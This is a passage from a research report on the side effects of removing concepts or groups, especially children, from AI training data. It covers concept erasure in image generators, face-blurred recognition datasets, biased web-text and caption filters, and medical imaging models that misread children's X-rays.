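A model still has to draw something when a user asks for an erased concept. With methods like UCE, the developer chooses the replacement, but it can also appear in pictures of related concepts. Benitez Pereira and colleagues replaced "football field" with "the moon" in one test, and the moon then appeared in most of the pictures of basketball courts. Adding "crowded" to the prompt produced normal sports venues. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) includes in its tests the pictures an altered model draws in place of the erased concept, because they are evidence of how the erasure worked.

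Filtering removes data without replacing it, so the model has to fill the gap from what it learned from the remaining data. How well it can do so depends on what was removed.

Deschenaux, Krawczuk and colleagues (2024), in *Going beyond Compositions, DDPMs Can Produce Zero-Shot Interpolations*, tested whether an image generator can produce the middle of a range when trained only on the ends. They used a classifier to score faces in celebrity photographs from 0 (not smiling) to 1 (clearly smiling), then trained the generator only on faces near the two ends, for example those below 0.1 or above 0.9. With a modified sampling procedure, the model produced faces with slight smiles, although the training data should have contained none. They got similar results for other attributes and datasets. A few slight smiles may have slipped past the classifier, but probably not enough to explain this.

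This is interpolation, which means producing a value between those in the training data. A slight smile, for example, has to fall between a straight face and a broad grin. When a model combines concepts, by contrast, only the pairing is new. Extrapolation means producing a value beyond any in the data, and it is harder because the data constrains the answer from only one side. Pictures of adults from 20 to 80 show how skin and hair change with age, but not that a seven-year-old's head is larger in proportion to the body. Deschenaux and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work on extrapolation, in which the model needed a few examples from outside the original range.

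If a developer removed everyone between 35 and 45 from the training data, a model could probably fill the gap from younger and older people. Removing everyone under 18 takes away one end of the age range, so the model would have to extrapolate. This is consistent with the teenagers that Creţu and colleagues' filtered models drew when asked for a child, although some pictures of children remained in the data.

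A model that can fill a gap does not necessarily do so by default. After a filter removes pictures of children, the data still includes young women and mothers, so a model can probably combine the two if a user asks for a young mother. If the user types only "mother", the model produces whatever is typical of the remaining pictures. Deschenaux and colleagues likewise had to change how they sampled from the model to get slight smiles. A model's ability to interpolate may therefore help only users who know what is missing and ask for it.

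### What applies to filtering

Erasing a concept and filtering it out of the training data put different related concepts most at risk. Erasure changes features that a model has already learned, so it threatens other concepts that share those features, even if they never appeared in the same pictures. Filtering threatens concepts that appeared in the same pictures as the filtered one, such as playgrounds in pictures of children, whether or not they look alike. A model trained without Pikachu would still learn yellow from bananas and lemons.

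The two lists overlap. Either method could degrade a model's images of young-looking women, because they share features with children and detectors also mistake them for children. Both methods might also affect images of mothers, but not necessarily in the same way. A model trained on the full dataset has learned from many images of young mothers, and nothing in these benchmarks suggests that erasing "child" would make the mothers it generates look older. Nobody seems to have checked. A good start would be to erase "child" from Creţu and colleagues' unfiltered models and repeat the same requests for mothers, women and playgrounds, so that the effects of erasure and filtering could be compared directly.

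The size of the damage does not carry over to a model trained without the concept either. The loss of a quarter or a third of neighbouring concepts reflects particular editing methods applied to versions of Stable Diffusion, and a better method could reduce it without any change to the data. The same way of testing can still be used, which means choosing neighbours before looking at the results, including some related by association as well as by appearance, and comparing them with unrelated concepts.

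Related concepts are easier to protect when a developer erases a concept from a finished model than when they filter the training data. The original model can still draw a young mother or a playground, so the developer can use its pictures as examples of what to keep. A developer who filtered the data from the start has no such model and has to find those pictures elsewhere.

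## Recognition models trained without people or without faces

The strongest evidence that a developer can leave people out of training data without making a model much worse comes from recognition models, which label or locate what is in a picture rather than generating one. Several teams have blurred the faces in a training set, or removed every picture of a person, and found that their models lost very little accuracy. Much of this work dates from 2021, but tests from 2025 and 2026 had mostly similar results.

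Developers usually train a recognition model in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns general visual features, such as edges, textures and shapes, from a large collection of pictures. Developers then fine-tune it for a particular task, such as finding people in street scenes. A group can be missing from the first stage but present in the second, and this matters a great deal.

### Blurred faces in ImageNet

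ImageNet is a collection of labelled pictures that researchers have long used to train and compare recognition models. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021), Yang, Yau and colleagues studied its most popular version, which has about 1.4 million pictures in 1,000 categories. Only three categories are kinds of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), but people often appear in the others, holding an object or standing behind it. The team used a commercial face detector, paid workers to correct its mistakes, and found faces in 17% of the pictures. The share ranged from 97.5% for bridegrooms to 0.1% for a species of saltwater fish.

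The team trained 15 network designs on the original pictures and on copies with blurred faces, three times each. Blurring lowered the share of pictures that a model labelled correctly by 0.7 percentage points on average, from about 70%. The share with the correct label among the model's top five predictions fell by 0.4 points, from about 89%. Covering the faces with a grey box lowered the two shares slightly more, by 0.9 and 0.7 points.

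Accuracy fell much more for objects that people wear or hold near their faces. On the five-guess measure, it fell by 8.9 percentage points for harmonicas, 8.7 for masks and 6.0 for snorkels. In those categories, faces covered between a quarter and a third of the object's area.

These losses occur when an object appears in the same part of the picture as a face. Blurring a face also blurs a harmonica, for example. More than 90% of the volleyball pictures contain a face too, but blurring the players' faces leaves the ball visible. A filter that deleted every picture with a face would remove nearly all the volleyballs. Blurring is therefore much milder than the child filters that Creţu and colleagues tested.

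Yang and colleagues also blurred the faces in the test pictures. Some of the drop for harmonicas must therefore have come from the blur hiding the harmonica during the test, rather than from the model learning less about them in training.

A big change in accuracy on one concept doesn't always mean that a model has become worse at recognising it. Blurring faces lowered accuracy for Eskimo dogs by 12.8 points and raised it for Siberian huskies by 16.9, although most pictures of either breed contain no human face. The two breeds look so alike that a model's choice between them is close to arbitrary, and blurring changed which one the models chose more often. On the five-guess measure, both changes almost disappeared.

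Blurring also didn't stop the models from learning about faces. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) presents a program that describes what each unit in a network responds to. The program found 213 units that responded to human faces in models trained on the ordinary pictures, and 142 in models trained on the blurred ones. Some faces had escaped the blurring, and the outlines of heads remained. Either might explain the 142 units.

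### Pretraining on pictures with no people

For a stricter test, Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues (2021) built *PASS*, a dataset of 1.4 million Flickr pictures without people. Detectors removed pictures containing faces or bodies, and paid annotators checked the rest. They flagged about 2% of these, mostly for car licence plates. The researchers examined 2,000 of the annotators' decisions and found only two minor misses.

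PASS has no labels, so the team mainly used a method in which the network learns to match two altered crops of the same picture. They then fine-tuned each network on COCO photographs, which contain many people. The table gives average precision, a score out of 100, for detecting people and for dense pose estimation, which matches points on a person's body in a photograph to points on a three-dimensional body model.

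| Pretraining pictures | Detecting people | Dense pose |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 55.5 | 65.0 |
| ImageNet with people removed | 55.4 | 64.8 |
| PASS | 55.5 | 64.9 |
| Flickr pictures chosen like PASS, but with people left in | 55.6 | not reported |

The two Flickr datasets are the fairest comparison because they differ mainly in whether the team filtered out people. People appeared in 57% of the unfiltered pictures, but including them improved detection by only 0.1 points.

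The team also tested how well models locate body joints after fine-tuning on a small sample of COCO. The model pretrained on PASS scored 40.0, compared with 39.7 for one pretrained on ImageNet with labels and 25.9 for one with no pretraining. The researchers had the resources for only one pretraining run per dataset, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little, but a large loss would have been obvious.

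The models didn't need to see people in pretraining because fine-tuning included pictures of them. The training pictures for dense pose alone show about 99,000 people. Yang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for one of their results. They fine-tuned models to recognise facial features such as smiles and glasses. Six of the eight network designs did at least as well after pretraining on blurred faces, and the other two lost three to five points. Pretraining may teach mostly simple features that are useful for any picture, so the model can learn about faces during fine-tuning.

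Asano and colleagues warn that PASS "cannot be used to learn models of people" on its own.

### When there is less later training

The loss in performance is larger when a developer limits the second stage of training. In one common test, the developer freezes the network after pretraining and trains only a simple classifier on top of it, so the network can't learn new features for the task.

Asano and colleagues removed every ImageNet picture in which a detector found a person. For a network trained with ImageNet's labels, this lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 76.3% to 69.1%, about ten times the average loss from blurring faces. Its accuracy at recognising places fell from 51.5% to 40.0%. The smaller dataset may explain some of the loss. But when the network learned without labels, the same removal lowered its ImageNet accuracy by only about two points and did not reduce its accuracy on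 places. Perhaps the loss is greater with labels because removing people nearly empties categories such as bridegroom.

In *Learning Human Action Recognition Representations Without Real Humans*, Zhong, Mishra and colleagues (2023) compared both kinds of second stage on recognising human actions. They erased the people from up to 150,000 short videos of human actions and filled the gaps with plausible background. After pretraining on these videos, the models had to recognise actions in six other collections, which did show people. The table gives average accuracy.

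| Pretraining videos | After full fine-tuning | With the network frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 68.1% | 48.4% |
| People erased | 65.6% | 42.4% |
| People erased, plus videos of virtual people | 67.0% | 47.9% |
| None | 15.1% | not reported |

A video without its people still contains useful clues; for example, an empty swimming pool suggests swimming. Erasing people lowered scores by 2.5 points with full fine-tuning and 6.0 with the network frozen. On a collection taken mostly from films, the drop with a frozen network was 11.4 points.

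Adding videos of computer-generated people recovered most of the loss. A developer of recognition models could similarly address the privacy objection by using images of virtual children instead of photographs of real ones, but this would not address the abuse objection to image generators.

### Newer and larger tests

The 2021 experiments used datasets that are small by current standards. In *Privacy Blur* (2025), Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test at Meta and then trained a version of CLIP from scratch on 2.1 billion captioned pictures. They tested the CLIP model without fine-tuning it first.

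| Test | Original faces | Blurred faces | Black box over faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model trained on ImageNet | 75.85% | 74.98% | 75.09% |
| CLIP model, tested on ImageNet | 64.83% | 64.35% | 64.38% |
| CLIP model, tested on CIFAR-100 | 72.75% | 70.64% | 71.95% |
| Dense pose (average precision) | 63.5 | 61.7 | 61.0 |

The drop in accuracy on ImageNet stayed below one point even with billions of pictures. *DataComp* (2023), a project that compares ways of choosing web pictures for training, also found that blurring faces made little difference to models of this kind. The drop was larger on CIFAR-100, whose 100 categories include babies, boys and girls. But it may have nothing to do with people, because a black box removes more of a face than blurring does and lowered accuracy less. Accuracy for each category would help settle this.

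The dense pose results are more informative. Mahloujifar and colleagues blurred faces in the images used to train the model on this task, and its score fell by 1.8 points. The drop was only 0.1 points when Asano and colleagues removed people from the pretraining images alone. The two teams used different methods, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they fit the idea that the second stage, training on the task itself, matters most.

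Training on anonymised pictures can make a detector only slightly worse at finding people. *R-LiViT* (2025), a dataset of roadside pictures, includes a test in which researchers fine-tuned detectors on original and anonymised versions. When tested on unaltered pictures, one detector scored 37.65 at finding people after training on the originals and 37.55 after training on the anonymised versions. However, *Evaluating the Impact of Data Anonymization on Image Retrieval* (2026) cites earlier research in which anonymisation did more harm to smaller models and to models that used higher-resolution pictures.

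Replacing faces may work better than hiding them. *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?* (Hukkelås and Lindseth, 2023) examined how anonymising training images affects detection, object outlining and pose estimation. It found that anonymisation often makes training data less useful, but that realistic artificial faces caused only a minimal loss.

*Unsafe2Safe* (Dinh and Jin, 2026) automates a broader kind of replacement. One model flags a picture with private details and writes a caption that omits them. A language model then writes instructions for changing those details, and an image editor redraws the picture. Dinh and Jin report that models trained on the edited pictures classified and captioned images about as accurately as models trained on the originals. However, to remove identifiable people from a dataset, the method relies on an image editor that learned to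 draw people from pictures of them in other data.

### Children in the data but not in the labels

A group can also be present in the training data but missing from the answers a model is allowed to give. Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Evaluating CLIP*, using 10,000 pictures from FairFace, a dataset of faces labelled by age, sex and race. They asked CLIP to choose one label for each picture. The labels combined seven races with "man" or "woman", and the researchers added four non-human labels, such as "animal" and "gorilla", and three related to crime, such as "thief". They included these insulting labels to see whom CLIP would apply them to.

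*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that the model gave crime-related labels to about 18% of people aged 20 or under, compared with about 12% of those between 20 and 60. It gave non-human labels to 14% of the younger group and 4.9% of people overall. The researchers then added "child" as a label option without changing the model. The paper gives the share of each age group that received either kind of insulting label.

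| Age | Without "child" on the list | With "child" on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% |

CLIP had to choose one of the labels it was given, and a picture of a six-year-old is probably a poor match for both "man" and "woman". Adding a suitable label fixed most of the problem for young children and about half of it for teenagers, but did little for adults. Error rates also varied by race. CLIP gave non-human labels to about 14% of images of Black people, the highest rate for any race.

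These figures describe one model from 2021, and a different list of labels would have produced different rates. Adding the word "child" to the list worked without new training because CLIP had already learned to connect the word with pictures of children. It would do much less for a model that had seen no such pictures.

### Why image generators may lose more

When a recognition model receives a picture of a child, the input already contains the child's proportions and features, and the model only has to connect them with an answer. An image generator has no such picture, so it has to supply those proportions and features from what it learned in training.

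The tasks also require different amounts of detail. A recognition model can identify a harmonica from the part that sticks out beside a player's cheek. A generator asked for a harmonica player has to draw the whole face, and viewers will notice if it is wrong.

The most important difference is that a hospital can pretrain a model on adults' scans and then fine-tune it on children's, but a developer who wants a generator that can't draw children has to leave them out of every stage of training. OpenAI's GLIDE, for example, had no later stage that included people.

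Some direct evidence suggests that generators are more sensitive to blurred faces. *Unlocking Pre-trained Image Backbones for Semantic Image Synthesis* (2023) reports a test of OASIS, a generator that turns a map of labelled regions, such as "person" and "road", into a picture. Training on blurred faces worsened its FID by 1.8 on a dataset of everyday scenes, 0.8 on a second general dataset and 0.3 on street scenes. Its score for matching pictures to the requested maps fell by 5.0, 3.9 and 0.4 points respectively.

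FID and accuracy use different scales, so these losses can't show exactly how much more a generator's performance drops. The researchers also compared their training runs with another team's published results, which may account for some of the difference. On the other hand, they calculated FID using blurred pictures, so drawing blurred faces would not have worsened the model's score, though a user who wanted a portrait would consider that a serious fault.

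Blurring children's faces would at least keep playgrounds and mothers in a generator's training data. But the generator would probably learn to draw children with blurred faces, which would be useless to an illustrator. The data would also still show the rest of each child's body, so blurring would do little to address the abuse objection.

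## Filters on web text and captions, and the groups they remove

Developers also filter the web text used to train language models and the captioned pictures used to train models such as CLIP. They usually want to remove pornography, insults or badly matched captions, but the filters also remove some groups of people more often than others. For text, researchers have counted what the filters removed and trained models on filtered and unfiltered text.

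### A list of forbidden words

C4 (the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus) is a collection of 365 million English web pages on which Google trained its T5 language model. Its makers started with pages from April 2019 in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Among other steps, they dropped every page that contained even one word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", whatever the page was about. The list was originally used to stop a search engine from suggesting those words.

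*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without this blocklist. The blocklist removed about 30 million of 395 million pages (8%), but 21% of the text. The removed pages were therefore about three times as long as the others on average, probably in part because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

To see what the removed pages were about, the team used a program to sort 100,000 of them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered hate speech, medicine, law, religion and infant care. Some of the remaining pages did contain hate speech, but the filter, which was aimed at obscenity, clearly removed a lot of ordinary text too, including advice for parents.

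Words for sexual orientations, such as "lesbian" and "gay", had the strongest statistical association with removal, ahead of words for races and ethnicities. Dodge and colleagues report this association as pointwise mutual information, the measure Qu and Xie used for pairs of words, rather than as removal rates. In a sample of 50 removed pages that they read, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. The sample is small, but it suggests that the developers did want to exclude most of the removed pages with these words. Keeping the rest would require a filter that considers context.

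The team did calculate removal rates for dialects of English, using a program trained on 60 million tweets and census data on the places they came from.

| Most likely dialect of the page | Share removed by the blocklist |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

The program classifies the language of a text, not its author, and it may be less accurate on web pages than on tweets. But the difference is large, and one cause is that the blocklist includes a slur that some Black speakers have reclaimed and use among themselves.

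However, African American English was already rare in C4 before the blocklist removed any pages. Judging from the removal rates, it made up about 0.11% of pages then, compared with 0.07% of the pages that remain, so the blocklist is not the main reason that C4 contains so little of the dialect.

More recent studies suggest the problem has continued. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that modern open text collections often underrepresent and misrepresent African American Language. In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters they describe. The filters reduced harmful content, but they also reduced the representation of groups vulnerable to discrimination.

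In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran the C4 blocklist and three other filters on newer web pages. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, the blocklist flagged 61.4% of those mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. It flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. These percentages exclude sentences that no filter flagged, so they overstate how often the blocklist would remove an ordinary sentence about a woman.

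Two students then judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged, including one on how to examine a wart. The researchers had chosen many of the sentences because the automated systems disagreed on them, so the share would probably be lower in a random sample. They studied gender and region but not age.

### Captions that match their pictures

The creators of large picture datasets also try to remove pairs in which the caption doesn't describe the picture. A common method uses CLIP to turn the picture and the caption into lists of numbers, v and t, and calculates

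similarity = (v · t) / (‖v‖ × ‖t‖)

The developer keeps the pairs whose similarity is above a threshold. This rule doesn't refer to people, unlike the child-related word lists that Creţu and colleagues tested.

*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on 12.8 million pairs of web pictures and captions from DataComp, using DataComp's threshold of 0.243, which keeps the top 30%. Captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" and "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity words. English captions passed 48% of the time, more often than those in any other common language, which is unsurprising because CLIP learned from English captions. Pictures from websites in non-Western countries also tended to pass less often.

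To study sex and age, Hong and colleagues used Amazon Rekognition on about 11,000 pictures with exactly one face. Pictures of men and boys outnumbered those of women and girls by 42% before filtering and by 64% afterwards. They call this "exclusion amplification", because the filter removed a larger share of the group that was already smaller.

The results also depended on age. Among people under 20, pictures of girls were more common than pictures of boys and passed the filter more often. Above 20 the pattern reversed. Pictures of men in their sixties, for example, were more common than pictures of women that age and more likely to pass. These comparisons are between the sexes, so they don't show whether the filter removed children more often than adults.

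The differences between these groups may exist because pictures of some groups come from websites with worse captions, rather than because CLIP scores the groups themselves differently. Hong and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. The sexes and ages are also estimates made by a program.

The LAION datasets went through the same kind of filter, with slightly different thresholds. The "unfiltered" LAION-Face pictures in Creţu and colleagues' experiment had therefore already passed one filter and may have contained too few boys before the researchers removed any children.

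### From skewed data to a changed model

Dodge et al. and Hong et al. measured how the filters changed the datasets but didn't test models trained on them, so their results don't show whether uneven removal affects a model. For image generators, the closest evidence comes from OpenAI. Its filters removed captions with "woman" more often than captions with "man", and the model trained on the filtered data produced fewer images of women. A more direct experiment exists for language models.

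Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained models with 1.4 billion weights from scratch on C4 and on three filtered versions of it. The filters used Perspective API, a program that scores how likely people are to consider a text toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or likely to drive someone out of a discussion. The loosest filter kept 85% of the documents, the next 57% and the strictest 22%.

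The researchers then measured each model's loss on text about different groups. A language model gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) based on the ones before it, and for a text of n tokens

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens)

A higher loss means the model predicts the text less well. Before filtering, the loss was practically the same on Wikipedia sentences about female actors (3.414) and male actors (3.412). Filtering raised both losses, but the loss for women rose more. The unfiltered model had a lower loss on text about Hispanic Americans (3.46) than on text about European Americans (3.68), but filtering raised the loss more for Hispanic Americans than for any other ethnic group. On tweets, the unfiltered model already had a higher loss on African American English (5.53) than on White-aligned English (4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

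The filters made the models less toxic. When the models wrote without a prompt, the strictest filter cut the chance that at least one of 25 passages was toxic from 16% to 4%. But that filter raised the model's general loss to about that of a model a third of its size. Accuracy on a test of predicting the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Human raters noticed little difference in how grammatical or comprehensible the models' writing was, so a developer relying on such ratings would have missed both the higher loss and the uneven effect on groups.

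This is good evidence that skewed filtering can change a model, but it doesn't test the C4 blocklist. All of the models learned from text that had already passed the blocklist, so the experiment measured the effect of adding a second filter. The comparison also lacked a model trained on an equally small random sample. Less data would raise the loss on everything, and might raise it more for groups with few examples to begin with. That could explain some of the result for African American English, but it is less plausible for female actors, since the unfiltered model did just as well on them as on male actors.

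Loss can also understate the damage. Suppose a developer filters a model's finished texts, accepting each with a probability of at least ε. The filtered system then produces any given text with at least ε times its original probability, so the loss per token on a text of n tokens can rise by at most −ln(ε)/n. If ε is 0.01 and the text has 100 tokens, the rise is less than 0.05. A filter could therefore make texts about actresses a hundred times rarer while barely changing the loss on them. Welbl and colleagues warn that similar problems can affect filtered training data.

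Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a similar pattern when they altered a finished model, GPT-2. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. One method, which steers the model away from toxic text as it writes, multiplied perplexity on harmless tweets by 2.1 for those in White-aligned English and by 4.3 for those that mentioned minority identities. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English, and at the strongest settings of another method the ratio approached 400. People who compared the models' writing also found that quality fell more when the prompt was in African American English, and that the altered models tended to change the subject.

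Xu and colleagues blame the labelled examples behind all the methods they tested. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse, and abusive comments often contain the name of the minority being attacked. A classifier trained on such examples learns to treat the dialect and the names of minorities as signs of toxicity. Xu and colleagues did not train a model from scratch, but a developer who filters training data with that classifier will have the same problem.

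Filtering out toxic text can also help the groups mentioned in that text. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes small models trained on a collection in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences significantly reduced the models' measured bias and slightly harmed their performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance as much but reduced bias less, so having less data does not fully explain the drop in bias. This is compatible with Welbl and colleagues' result, because a model trained on fewer insults about a group may stereotype it less and still be worse at predicting ordinary text about it.

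It is less clear whether filtering makes a model easier to control later. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that adding text from 4chan, an internet forum, to C4 made models more toxic at first but less toxic after the researchers steered them away from such output. A model may need to see some toxic language before a developer can teach it to avoid it.

### Why a technical subject is easier to remove than a group

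Removing a technical subject from training data can do very little harm to a model's other abilities. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text with and without a narrow area of biology relevant to weapons. Their stronger filter removed 8.4% of the documents from the main training stage and 9.4% from a shorter final stage. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 academic subjects. Some of the remaining text was repeated so that the filtered models trained on as much text in total as the unfiltered one, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of training on less text.

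Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed text on a much broader subject, medicine, from the training data. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, scored around chance on medical exams but did not get noticeably worse at questions on biology, other sciences or the humanities. Loss, a finer measure, did show a side effect. Across filters of different strengths, the models' loss on biology papers rose along with their loss on medical papers. Biology loss rose less when the filter removed only medical tokens than when it removed whole documents.

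A group of people is probably harder to remove than a topic like virology, because mentions of it are spread across almost every subject. Virology has its own vocabulary and appears mostly in scientific documents, while children appear in tax rules, recipes, novels, court reports and reviews of family cars. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every document has 30 sentences and that 2% of sentences, scattered at random, mention a child. About 45% of documents (1 − 0.98³⁰) would then contain at least one mention, so deleting those documents would remove nearly half the collection to get rid of 2% of the sentences. Real mentions cluster together, so the loss would be smaller, but the longest documents would still be the most likely to be deleted.

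Deleting single sentences or tokens would keep most of that text but be less thorough. The sentence "Emma starts school in September" is about a child but has no word for one. Even if a filter hid "Emma", a model would still learn something about children from the rest of the sentence. Small fragments can be enough to learn from. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from short passages quoted in its English training documents.

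What counts as text about a group is also unclear. A biography of an adult usually covers her childhood, and a guide for teachers concerns children even if it discusses only lesson plans. Filtering with a broad definition would remove much of what a model could learn about parents, teachers and paediatricians, while a narrow definition would leave plenty of information about children in the data.

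### A language model without children

Nobody seems to have tested a language model trained without text about children. The nearest experiment removed words spoken by children. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) describes small models trained on speech recorded around individual children. For each of ten children, the researchers trained one set of models with the child's own words removed and another with the same amount of speech removed at random.

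Models trained without the child's words needed 9.76 bits per word to predict new recordings, compared with 9.50 after random removal (fewer is better). They did worse for all ten children. The two sets of models scored about the same on two tests of grammar, so a developer who ran only those tests would have seen no particular benefit from including the children's speech.

The models were tiny, and their training data still included adults talking to children and presumably about them. To test the effect of removing children as a subject, researchers could train three models on the same general collection of text, one with sentences about children removed, one with whole documents about children removed, and one with an equal amount of text removed at random. They would then need to measure how well each model handles text about parents, schools and children's medicine.

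## Medical imaging models trained without children

Medical imaging is the best-measured case of a legitimate use of AI that suffers when a group is missing from training data. Public collections of X-rays and other scans contain few children because hospitals scan adults far more often and can share adults' scans more easily, not because anyone set out to exclude children. Developers train diagnostic software on these collections, and doctors may then use it on children.

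Software that worked well for children would be valuable because pneumonia is still a leading cause of child deaths in low- and middle-income countries, where few specialists are available to read chest X-rays (Muringathuparambil, Maharaj and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging*).

### How few children the public datasets contain

For *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025) first checked where developers get their scans. Of 46 recent papers from a medical imaging conference, 37 used public datasets, and only one applied its work directly to children. The team then collected datasets from public archives, competitions, benchmarks and a list of the most cited datasets, and counted every patient aged 17 or under as a child. Where a dataset didn't list each patient's age, they looked for summary statistics or a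 description that ruled children out.

The journal version of the study, published in April 2026, covers 203 datasets, 135 of them with usable ages, according to AuntMinnie's *Children ‘almost invisible’ in public imaging datasets*. Children made up 6,026 of the 512,608 patients, or 1.2%. *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* (2026), from Cincinnati Children's, where Erdman works, compares this with children's 22% share of the American population. Their share of actual scans, about 4% in the United States, is a fairer comparison because healthy children seldom need scans. By that measure, the public datasets contain roughly a third as many children as expected.

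The shortage varies by type of scan. For each child's image, the datasets contain about 6 adult images for ultrasound, 128 for X-rays, 298 for MRI and 317 for CT. This is partly because doctors prefer ultrasound for children, since it involves no radiation. The X-ray figure understates the shortage for some uses. In the 2025 version of the study, 70% of the children's X-rays came from one dataset for estimating bone age, which is little use for building a model to read chest X-rays. Lu, Hua and Erdman report in *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, a summary for Microsoft Research, that of almost 19,000 MRI images suitable for training models to diagnose diseases such as cancer, five came from children.

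*Current challenges for global equity related to the implementation of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the shortage of children's scans to limited research funding, stricter consent rules and concerns about privacy. Many childhood diseases are also rare. Erdman and colleagues' count understates how many children's scans exist, because it leaves out datasets that require the owner's permission, including most of the childhood cancer datasets in one large archive. Developers have to apply for those scans but can download adult scans directly.

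### Why a healthy infant's heart can look enlarged

Doctors can judge the size of a heart on a chest X-ray with a simple ratio:

cardiothoracic ratio = width of the heart / width of the chest

To assess heart size on a chest X-ray, radiologists divide the width of the heart by the width of the chest. In adults, they commonly treat a ratio above 0.5 as a sign of cardiomegaly, an abnormally large heart. Children have larger hearts relative to their chests, so the acceptable limit is higher for them. A hypothetical healthy infant with a heart 5.5 cm wide and a chest 10 cm wide has a ratio of 0.55, which is normal for her but would suggest cardiomegaly in an adult.

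Erdman and colleagues tested whether models trained on adults make this mistake. They trained four networks to detect cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), each on a different large collection of mostly adult chest X-rays. Two collections came from the United States, one from Spain and one from Vietnam. They set each network's threshold, the score above which it reports cardiomegaly, using patients from the same collection it was trained on. Then they ran all four networks on X-rays of healthy children aged 10 or under from a Vietnamese hospital.

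The networks wrongly flagged enlarged hearts more often in younger children. The correlation between age and the false positive rate was −0.93, and the rate reached 50% for children under two. If 1 infant in 100 had an enlarged heart, a tool with that rate would raise about 50 false alarms for every real case, and doctors would soon ignore the tool.

Differences between hospitals probably don't explain the errors, because younger children had higher error rates even within the same hospital. Correcting the contrast of children's X-rays, which tends to be lower because hospitals use less radiation for them, did not remove the errors either. Two of the four training collections included some children but hardly any infants. The networks therefore had to extrapolate to the youngest patients, as an image generator trained only on adults does when it generates a child.

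All the children in the test were healthy, so the test measured only false alarms. Erdman and colleagues also didn't train a comparison model on children, so their study doesn't show how much of the error better data could remove.

### Commercial tools and older children

Software sold for use on adults has made similar mistakes. HealthITAnalytics describes a test on 2,273 children's chest X-rays, in which the software flagged 433 as abnormal and a radiologist judged 171 of those to be normal. Ignoring the software's findings about heart size reduced these false alarms by less than a third, to 118. Age mattered more, since children aged two or under made up 81.5% of the patients the software got wrong. When the researchers excluded both those children and the findings about heart size, the software was about 96% accurate.

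Results are much better when the test leaves out infants. In *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (Agarwal, Rau and colleagues, 2025), a commercial tool for adults achieved an AUC of 0.94 on children aged 2 to 14. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The test kept the tool's adult threshold. A model trained only on adult scans may therefore work fairly well for a ten-year-old and badly for a baby, and a single figure for "children" would hide the difference.

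Software designed for adults can also miss illness in children. Health Imaging's *AI primed for pulmonary nodule detection in adults, falls short* reports a test of a Siemens Healthineers program that looks for lung nodules (small lumps) on CT scans. On scans of 30 children with 109 nodules, the program found 39% of the nodules when the scan slices were 1 mm thick and 26% when they were 3 mm thick. The improvement with thinner slices suggests that some nodules were too small to show up well in the thicker ones. Thirty children is a small sample, but a program that misses most of the nodules is not ready for use on its own.

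### An experiment that changed the share of women

Children differ from adults in many ways besides their share of the training data, so none of these tests can prove that having few children in the data caused the errors. To test that, a researcher would have to vary the share of children and keep everything else the same. None of these studies did this, but *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020) did so for women.

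The researchers used ChestX-ray14, which contains 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), labeled for 14 diseases. They trained networks on sets in which women supplied 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images. Every set was the same size, and the men's and women's sets contained equal numbers of images showing each disease. Otherwise, a network might do worse on women merely because it had been trained on fewer images of ill women. They repeated the experiment with 20 random divisions of the data and tested every network on men and women separately.

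Networks trained only on men or only on women had a lower AUC on the other sex. The result held for three network designs and for CheXpert, a second collection of X-rays, from Stanford Hospital. Larrazabal and colleagues chart the size of the drop for each disease but don't give a single overall number.

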